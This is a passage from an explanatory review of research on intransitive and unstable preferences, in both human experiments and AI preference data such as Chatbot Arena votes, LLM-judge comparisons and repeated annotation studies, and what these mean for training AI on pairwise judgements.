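The second line doesn't contain $p$, so we can calculate how often people make errors from the rate of contradictions, whatever they prefer. If 18% of pairs of answers contradict each other, the error rate is 10%.

Two people might each mistakenly choose the option they like less 10% of the time. One ranks the options A, B, C. The other truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

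| | True ranking | True cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses in a cycle in one set of answers | 9% | 73% |
| Repeats the same cycle in a second set | 0.7% | 53% |

A single cycle is weak evidence of a cyclic preference, because many people whose true preferences form a ranking will produce one by accident. Repeating the same cycle is much stronger evidence, and the full model uses this to estimate how many people truly have each pattern of preferences.

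Such estimates have been low. In a 2007 study by Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez, 327 people twice compared versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times as large. They used the model to estimate that about 1% of participants were truly intransitive for one group of three gambles. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (2009), Birnbaum and Schmidt tested two other theories that predict cycles. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the results were consistent with everyone being transitive.

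In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the moral choices of all 28 participants were also consistent with transitive preferences. But a single ranking with only a little error fitted the choices poorly. The best explanation was that each person was uncertain and moved between several rankings.

### Evidence that some cycles are real

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, reanalysed seven earlier experiments and ran a new one under time pressure. They compared several explanations of each person's choices instead of applying one test to everybody. Most people were transitive, some better described by a fixed ranking with errors and others by a ranking that varied. People tended to stay the same type across conditions. If annotators are like these participants, no single model of noise will suit them all.

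Some people's choices do seem to violate transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues review Tversky's experiment and four replications. Across the replications, earlier analyses had found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. Ranyard and colleagues then fitted two models that allow preference cycles. In one, people ignore differences below a threshold, much as in Tversky's rule. In the other, they weigh every difference in odds and prizes. For two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions, one of these models fitted best and predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

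A model that predicts cycles can fit a person's choices well even if their preferences are transitive. In Tversky's experiment, six people's majority choices formed cycles. For five of them, a transitive model and a model that predicts cycles both fit well. With 20 answers per pair, many people are too close to the boundary between transitive and cyclic preferences to classify.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the time people take to choose as evidence. People answer quickly and consistently when they clearly prefer one option, and slowly and less consistently when they are close to indifferent. If cycles came from errors, most should include at least one slow choice. They examined two earlier experiments in which participants' majority choices formed about 21% and 15% of the possible cycles. Every choice was fast for that person in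 54% of these cycles in the first experiment and 90% in the second. If half of all choices were fast and speed were unrelated to cycles, at most one in eight cycles would consist entirely of fast choices.

This simple count doesn't rule out a changing ranking, because the first adviser could choose the nearest place instantly every day and still produce a cycle of fast choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore also apply a stricter test, which combines how often and how quickly people chose each option. They still find a substantial number of cycles that, they argue, no combination of transitive preferences and noise could explain. Their conclusion depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger, which is well established in general but might not hold for every person or kind of choice.

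Even the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues may contain a real cycle. Birnbaum points to one student who chose the larger prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in three neighbouring pairs of gambles, but chose the better odds 80% of the time when comparing the first and last gambles in that series. The full cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the student's choices were independent and came from rankings, the chance of this would be under 1%, although the pattern could have appeared in any of five groups of four gambles. The student's violation of the triangle inequality wasn't statistically significant.

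The experiments suggest that stable cycles exist but are uncommon, and that they appear mainly when researchers choose options to produce them. Estimates of the share of participants who have them range from about 1% to 25%. Much of that range comes from differences in the options and in what researchers count as a cycle, so we can't use it to estimate how common cycles are among people in general.

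### What makes AI replies similar

None of these experiments asked people to compare AI replies, so they don't show how often annotators' preferences form cycles. Typical preference datasets don't show this either, because they compare each reply with only one other. Scores and ranked lists don't help, because they can't contain a cycle even if the same person's pairwise choices would.

Replies do have some of the features that produced cycles in the laboratory. The first is that they often have several qualities in tension. Tversky describes people who compare options one quality at a time and then add up the advantages and disadvantages. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between two options on quality $i$, and $\phi_i$ determines how much that difference counts, they prefer the first option when

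$$\phi_1(\delta_1) + \phi_2(\delta_2) + \phi_3(\delta_3) > 0$$

Suppose an annotator sees three replies with these qualities:

| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If each point of difference counts equally, all three replies are tied. But suppose large differences stand out, so that a difference of 2 counts four times as much as a difference of 1. A then beats B, because its lead in accuracy counts for 4 and its deficits in brevity and kindness count for 1 each. B beats C in the same way on brevity, and C beats A on kindness. The annotator considers every quality in every comparison and still has cyclic preferences. Tversky proved that, with three or more qualities, people who choose by weighing the differences in each quality are certain to avoid cycles only if they count every difference in proportion to its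 size.

Small differences can have a similar effect when they accumulate. Tversky imagines someone who plans to buy a basic car for $2,089. Power steering, a good radio and power brakes each seem worth a little more. After several such additions, the price is $2,593 and the buyer would rather have the basic car. Similarly, each extra caveat in a reply may seem worth one more sentence, but a reader might prefer the original short answer to the version with ten caveats. In the most common cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found in their data, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them in one large one.

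Cycles should also be more common among replies of similar overall quality. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) separate preferences into a ranking and a cyclic part, much as Huang and colleagues do. Suppose the ranking puts A ahead of B by $\alpha$ and B ahead of C by $\alpha$, while the cyclic part adds $\beta$ to A over B, to B over C and to C over A. C then beats A only if $\beta$ is greater than $2\alpha$. The same cyclic tendency could therefore produce a cycle among three similarly good drafts of an apology, but not if one draft was clearly rude.

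Replies may also produce fewer cycles than gambles. Tversky built his options so that every gain in one quality came with a loss in another, whereas one reply to a prompt is often simply better than another. Birnbaum suspects that the few real cycles in Tversky's data arose because two discs with slightly different odds looked the same, which would make the cycles partly a result of how the gambles were displayed, though small differences in accuracy may be just as hard to see. The layout of the task could matter too. Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one after another, and to compare quality by quality when the qualities come one at a time. An annotator who reads one long reply and then the next may therefore have more transitive preferences than one who fills in a form about accuracy, then length, then tone.

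To measure the rate directly, the same annotator would have to compare every pair among at least three replies to a prompt, then do it again after working on other prompts. Letting annotators say they have no preference would also help, because forcing a choice between equally good replies produces cycles by chance. Twenty repetitions, as in the gambling experiments, would probably not work, because people remember a reply about a lease much better than the size of a black sector on a disc, and many would just repeat their first answer.

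## Do pooled judgements of AI replies form cycles?

Pooling many people's votes can produce a cycle even if few individuals have cyclic preferences, as the votes of the lawyer, the landlord and the tenant did. Chatbot Arena has published enough votes to look for one. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better reply or call a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a single score.

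### Testing Bradley-Terry on 1.8 million votes

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry model on about 1.8 million votes on 129 language models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so two models' results against a third predict their results against each other. If A beats C with log-odds of 1.0 and B beats C with log-odds of 0.6, A should beat B with log-odds of 0.4, or 60% of the time. Bakshi and colleagues averaged these predictions over all the opponents two models shared, then compared the average with the votes between those two models. The prediction and the result come from separate votes, so random error in one doesn't affect the other.

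Llama 3 comes in versions with 70 billion parameters (70B) and 8 billion (8B). Their results against other models imply that 70B should win 60.3% of direct comparisons between the two. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 that didn't end in a tie. With that many votes, the standard error of the observed figure is only about half a percentage point.

If Bradley-Terry held everywhere, a graph of actual log-odds against predicted log-odds would have a slope of 1. For unrelated models the slope was 0.99, which is about as good a fit as anyone could ask for. For related models it was steeper. Bakshi and colleagues also estimated all the scores together with a multiplier $k$ for each kind of relationship:

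$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = k\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

| Relationship | Example | Slope | Multiplier $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | GPT-4 and Llama 3 | 0.99 | 1 (by definition) |
| Same company, different generation | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Different sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and from June 2023 | 1.28 | 1.37 |

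With a multiplier of 1.37, a model that Bradley-Terry expects to win 70% of the time wins 76%.

Thurstone's theory predicts this pattern because it includes a correlation between the impressions that two options make. Suppose both Llama models often use bullet points. A voter who hates bullet points will mark both down, which affects their comparisons with another company's model but cancels out when the two are compared with each other. With less irrelevant variation, the better model wins more reliably. If the impressions made by unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions of one model.

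The result held up in several checks. New models are often compared with their predecessors soon after launch, when unusual visitors or prompts might distort the votes, but dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The treatment of ties matters more. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions, against 35% for unrelated models, and the main analysis leaves ties out. When Bakshi and colleagues included all ties, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.21, while the other two hardly changed. A smaller set of votes from 2025 on 53 newer models gave multipliers of 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from the same company. Each of these is imprecise, but together they differ from 1.

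### A wrong probability but the right winner

None of this is evidence of cycles. Multiplying a difference in scores by a positive number never changes its sign, so people still choose the higher-scoring model more than half the time. Suppose A scores 1.0 more than B, another version of the same model, and B scores 0.2 more than C, an unrelated model. With a multiplier of 1.37 for A and B, people choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 77%. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, because 77% is less than 80%, but the moderate and weak conditions hold and the ranking is still A, B, C.

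Bakshi and colleagues also tried predictive models that can represent cycles, including the one that turns each competitor into a vector. If strong cycles were common, these models should have predicted new votes better than single scores did. They reduced the average prediction error by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than single scores on pairs of language models that were missing from the training data. This is good evidence against strong cycles between language models, but weaker evidence against slight ones, since accounting for a cycle of 51% majorities would barely improve predictions.

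Correcting for related models also left the leaderboard almost unchanged. The largest change was 8 Elo points, which would raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51%, and no two related models with a version or size in common swapped places. The scores are stable because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company checking whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many the company collected.

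Bakshi and colleagues discuss two other papers from 2026 that find different faults in single scores. In *Attention limited reward learning*, Xing also finds that Arena votes violate the Bradley-Terry rule, and explains this by voters' limited attention. That explanation predicts less decisive votes on pairs that are hard to tell apart, but near-copies produce more decisive ones. In *Pluralistic leaderboards*, Haghtalab and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can lack a formal kind of stability because voters differ. Arena's votes can't show whether the pattern among related models comes from differences between voters or from how each voter compares similar replies.

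### Cycles below a clear winner

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked for cycles in seven datasets of pairwise votes, five from Arena and two from the research group TIGER-Lab. They wanted an efficient way to find the best model from such votes, and needed to know what they could safely assume about them. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in all seven datasets and four contained a cycle, but every dataset had one model that beat all the others.

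| Task | Model that beat all the others | Any cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Making images (Arena) | An unnamed model, A | Yes |
| Writing text (Arena, five newer models) | Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| Answering questions about images (Arena) | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Yes |
| Searching the web (Arena) | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | No |
| Writing text (Arena, 2023) | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Making videos (TIGER-Lab) | StableVideoDiffusion | Yes |
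| Making images (TIGER-Lab) | PlayGroundV2.5 | No |

Near-copies may explain some failures of the strong condition. Gharat and colleagues give one example of a failure for each dataset. They name the three models involved in six of these examples, and in four of those six, at least two of the models are related. One of the four involves three Gemini models, and another involves DeepSeek's R1 and V3. This could be a coincidence, since some datasets include several models from the same company.

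The cycles are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because Gharat and colleagues identified them directly from the observed percentages. In Arena's image-making data, model B beat D with 52% of the votes, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split at two standard errors takes about 10,000 votes on that pair. B, C, D and a fourth model, E, all got between 48% and 52% of the votes against one another. If the four were equally good and a coin toss decided each of the six pairings, only 24 of the 64 possible sets of results would form a ranking, so a cycle would appear 62.5% of the time. Model A, by contrast, won at least 60% of the votes against every other model.

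The cycle in the 2023 text data is weaker still. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) had already reported it in the same 33,000 conversations. It involved three models from the lower half of a field of 20. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two, and GPT4All beat RWKV by two. If one voter had switched sides in either of the two close contests, the result would have been a tie instead of a cycle. A method built for cycles can amplify this kind of noise. A maximal lottery over the three models gives GPT4All 83% of the probability because the widest margin is between its two rivals, even though GPT4All won its own contest by only two votes.

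If one model beats all the others, cycles among the rest don't affect which model is best. Liu and colleagues prove that an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of options grows, but their theorems assume that no option is far better than the rest. The datasets here include models of very different quality, and GPT-4's lead in 2023 did not depend on how the weak models ranked against each other.

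### Many prompts or one

Arena's votes compare language models over many prompts, whereas the alignment problem concerns replies to a single prompt. Models can form a cycle even if the replies to each prompt don't, and the reverse is also possible.

Pooling prompts can create a cycle, just as pooling people did with the three explanations of the lease. If everyone ranked models A, B and C one way on coding, another on poetry and a third on personal advice, the pooled majorities could form a cycle even though everyone agreed about every prompt. Pooling can also hide cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one on half of the prompts, and the reverse on the other half, every pooled contest is a tie. So the Arena results don't set even an upper limit on how often replies to one prompt form cycles.

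Bakshi and colleagues could control for prompts only roughly. For newer votes, they sorted the prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. The multipliers for related models didn't shrink, so differences between broad topics don't explain them. Differences within a topic still might, because two coding prompts can favour different models.

They also examined PRISM, the dataset in which participants wrote their own prompts. In it, 1,396 people rated two to four replies to the same prompt side by side. After adjusting for each model's average rating, the correlation between ratings of replies was 0.50 for two versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models. With both the person and the prompt held fixed, this supports the explanation based on shared impressions, although ratings can't form a cycle.

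A collection of human judgements of text summaries, released in 2020, comes closer to the formal problem. It contains 177,467 usable comparisons of summaries of 21,462 texts, mostly Reddit posts, or about eight comparisons per text. Bakshi and colleagues gave each summary its own score and tested whether people judged two summaries by the same model more decisively than other pairs. The multiplier for same-model pairs was 1.17 over the whole collection, but only 1.02 and 1.08 when they analysed its two parts separately, and they consider the result inconclusive. Because each summary has a single score, their analysis doesn't show how often the comparisons form cycles. Researchers could count cycles in the same data wherever labellers compared all three pairs among three summaries.

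Another experiment shows how much the prompt can matter. It tests Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom implies that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. More plausibly, the commuter will still drive about half the time and split the other trips between the two buses.

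Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight models' replies to 200 prompts, using four language models as judges. Each judge chose the best of three replies. In some trials, two replies came from related models and one from an outsider. In others, an unrelated reply of similar strength replaced one of the related pair. Pooled over prompts, the outsider's odds against the remaining reply were about 10% higher when the near-copy was present. When the researchers compared choices on the same prompt, the increase was only about 3% and could have been zero, although it was clear for two of the four judges. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the pooled effect. Some of the apparent failure of Bradley-Terry in pooled votes may therefore disappear once the prompt is fixed.

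### When the judge is a language model

A language model used in place of human annotators can judge every pair among several replies, which few people would have the patience to do. This makes cycles easier to look for.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) checked for cycles in models' pairwise judgements of answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. It counted a group of three answers only if two of the verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, since otherwise the third verdict can't complete a cycle. The third verdict completed a cycle in 4.7% of these groups for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

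Randomness in the models' output is unlikely to explain much of this, because Jahan and colleagues set it to its minimum, asked each question three times and used the majority verdict. The order of the answers is a more likely cause. A judge that favours the first of two equally good answers will produce a cycle from three identical answers if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order, the accuracy of Llama and Gemini fell by about two percentage points, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Llama and Gemini also produced the most cycles, but three judges are too few to establish a link between order effects and cycles.

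Most of the human labels in the dataset can't show whether people are more consistent than these judges. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received a higher score. Like PRISM's ratings, such scores can't form a cycle.

Cycles can distort model rankings as well as training labels. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has a language model compare each competitor's replies with those of a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that judges' cyclic verdicts make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. The same happens in the 90-60-60 game, where A ranks above C if B is the baseline but below C if A is the baseline.

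### Several rankings in one model

A language model that contradicts itself might be switching between rankings, like the adviser who picks the nearest meeting place but starts from a different building each day. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose something similar in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs, and they presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

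Chawla and colleagues first measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity. Choices based on a single set of scores with independent random error satisfy that condition, so the researchers could estimate how large the departures would be by chance. The observed departures were larger in nearly every case, and remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

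They then fitted a model with up to five hidden rankings. For each comparison, the language model in effect draws ranking $m$ with probability $\pi_m$ and follows that ranking's scores $r_m$, except for a share $\alpha_m$ of occasions when it tosses a coin:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{m} \pi_m \left[\frac{\alpha_m}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_m}{1 + e^{-(r_m(A) - r_m(B))}}\right]$$

In most cases, this predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The number of rankings needed varied widely between models. On the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

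Judgements can split into several rankings without reflecting different values. City populations have correct answers, but when DeepSeek-R1 14B compared them, two of its rankings placed Denver third and its most common one placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. In the same analysis, people's answers to the moral dilemmas also split into several rankings, but these look much more like a real disagreement about values. The most common, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives.

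The study used jokes and cities, not replies to a user's prompt, so it doesn't show how many rankings an AI judge would use when labelling training data. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and Bakshi and colleagues' results suggest that similar replies produce correlated errors. A developer could begin to tell correlated errors from several rankings by asking the judge many times about every pair among several replies and checking which answers occur together.

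## Do people give the same answer when asked again or in another way?

Researchers can repeat a question to people as well as to language models, though people get bored and may remember their earlier answer. Psychologists measure test-retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. This differs from agreement between annotators, because two people who disagree may want different things, and each might repeat their own answer every time. Someone who contradicts their own earlier answer has made an error, changed their mind or had no settled preference.

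Typical preference datasets don't show how often people change their answers when asked again, because each annotator sees each pair of replies only once. The best evidence comes from studies that repeated questions, and the largest of these are about kidney transplants.

### The same choice on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, they described each patient by five features, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the time on the waiting list. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers switched the patients' sides and shuffled the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 82 people and analysed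 the answers of the 52 who made at least 300 of the 600 choices.

For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues counted how often a person gave their own most common answer. On three easy pairs, people did so 99.0% to 99.6% of the time on average. On three controversial pairs, where participants disagreed with one another, the average was 85.8% to 87.9%. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. The first study, which analysed 19 people and used four features, found 90% to 95% on its harder pairs, but only one of those pairs was controversial.

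This measure makes people look more consistent than they are. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often. A fairer figure is how often two answers from the same person differ. If the person gives their usual answer with probability $s$ and their answers are independent, this is $2s(1-s)$, or 24% when $s$ is 0.86. Participants' scores ranged from 50% to 100%, which lowers the average rate. Allowing for this spread, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair differed about 20% of the time.

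People contradicted one another much more often than they contradicted themselves. On one pair, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, even though most people had a fairly steady view. Two answers from different people would therefore differ about half the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 choices, with six cases that appeared twice. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest cases, while four favoured each patient in the two hardest. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often in cases with more trade-offs. By the formula above, two answers would differ roughly 11% to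 32% of the time. People who dropped out may have been less careful than those who stayed, in which case these rates are too low for people in general.

People change their answers to other moral questions at similar rates. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice some people to save others.

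On all three controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the main reason answers change. On one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. People were least stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally, and the correlation between stability and the difference in value was 0.43. The number of features on which the patients differ seems to matter less, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five.

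### Errors and changes of mind

If people waver at random around a fixed ranking, they should contradict themselves as often after one day as after ten. The answers in Converse's surveys fitted this pattern, but Keswani and colleagues found a small effect of time. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice of patient. The predictions tended to match less often when the sessions were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

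The overall level of agreement between such models is harder to interpret, because 60 choices are too few to determine exactly how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only about 89% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same real participant agreed on 80% or 83%, depending on the kind of model, and models of two different people agreed on 73% or 78%. More than half of the apparent change within a person would therefore appear even if nobody changed.

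Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups by whether their repeated answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the features they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
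| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much weight they gave each feature |

People in the first two groups may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness but follow those that came from reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

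Choices in the last group were the hardest to predict. A model based on Bradley-Terry, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first. That is partly true by definition, since nobody can reliably predict answers that keep changing. Predictions for this group also got worse over time, which is more informative. When Keswani and colleagues trained the model on the first, third or fourth session, errors rose as people made more choices after that session. When they trained it on the second, the rise was not quite statistically significant. This trend doesn't prove that people's preferences changed, because people who grew more careless with each session would produce the same trend.

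### AI replies after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study much closer to RLHF. Participants compared two replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one reply with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same reply preferred three days later | Agreement |
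|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% if everyone picked the reply they preferred 80% of the time on each occasion, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the cause is random error, strong preferences should be more stable than slight ones, and they were. But the sample is tiny, and the 15-point gap between the two has a standard error of about 11 points, even before allowing for all the answers coming from ten people.

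Some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals, because participants could answer "about the same", and doing so the second time counted as a change. Such ties made up 18% of answers across the study. At that rate, someone answering at random would pick the same reply again only 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences were probably better than guesses.

But these comparisons should have been easier than most annotation work, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had chosen pairs of replies that differed substantially. So it is surprising that participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" verdicts. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, which probably removed some noise but left a lot.

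People can judge other properties of AI replies more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. Each then saw three of the pairs again in reverse order, with at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. The short gap may have helped, since people could remember their answers from earlier in the same task.

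In the same study, each person's ratings of meaning were the most repeatable of the three, but different people agreed least about meaning, by the usual statistical measure. Their ratings of it differed by more than one point in 18.5% of comparisons, and asking each person again would not have removed that disagreement.

### Repeats and rewordings in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to score the similarity of each pair of prompts, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a person inconsistent if their ratings of the two prompts differed by at least 15 points.

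| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs rated at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Neither rate measures contradictions about identical material. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. The replies in the other 70 differed at least a little, so different ratings may have been justified. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore focused on 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model. Ratings in these cases differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. But the researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often people rate identical replies differently.

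Some of these differences may arise because PRISM participants rated several replies side by side. A participant might reasonably give the same greeting 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a rude one.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine preference that was still forming. All 18 cases about generic messages, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes. This pattern is largely a result of the coding method, because the coders used the type of content to choose the category, though Ghafouri and colleagues regard it as support for their scheme. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

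PluriHarms can be used to test whether people rate similar prompts consistently, but not whether they repeat their ratings, since nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be equivalent in meaning. People's ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave the maximum of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, and people rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Because the prompts in these pairs really did differ, many of the 15-point gaps in the headline rate could be correct judgements.

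The 16.7% figure is based on three pairs of prompts and depends on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgment that the prompts in each pair are equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would take apart an app without exploiting it, and the second comes from someone studying penetration testing. A careful reader could see a difference in risk. The study also had no exact repeats for comparison, so some of the large gaps may not come from the wording. In a small extra survey with minimal changes of wording, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores.

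Removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Removing any large group would change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. The upper limit of the scale may explain part of the difference in ratings. Still, a developer who used these ratings to decide which prompts a model should refuse would get a noticeably different policy depending on whose ratings they kept. Screening annotators by demographics, ideology or personality wouldn't help much, because these explained little of the inconsistency.

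### Ratings against comparisons

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers often chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of AI replies, seemed to find something similar. It used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. Thirteen people rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the replies in pairs. After the researchers pooled three people's answers for each item, the two methods produced different results for about 59% of pairs.

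| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparisons | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparisons | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

About three-quarters of the mismatches involve a tie, and only one pair in seven has opposite winners. The ratings and comparisons came from different people, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

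Another result from the same study shows how large that part could be. When a fourth person compared the same replies, their verdict matched that of the first three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons match 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). Changing the method therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person, so the 59% doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. The method may still have had some effect, because two groups of three should agree more often than one person and a group.

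People can also reach a different verdict when they rate two replies together than when they rate them one at a time. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings both ways on the same seven-point scale, and the verdicts differed on 58% of 500 pairs. Ties probably explain some of the disagreement here too, since annotators scored about 80% of single replies above 4, which leaves little room to separate them.

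Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM avoids the problem of different annotators by comparing each participant's own ratings and rankings, which agreed in 69% of cases. Disagreement between people and the passage of time can't explain the other 31%, but near-ties could, since someone who likes two replies about equally may put either one first. To show that the method itself matters, researchers would also need to know how often people pick the same favourite when they rank the replies twice.

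### Secretly swapped choices

People sometimes fail to notice when someone else changes their answer, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected.

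In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with one reply, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked why they preferred it. For four of the 20 pairs, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 people reported none.

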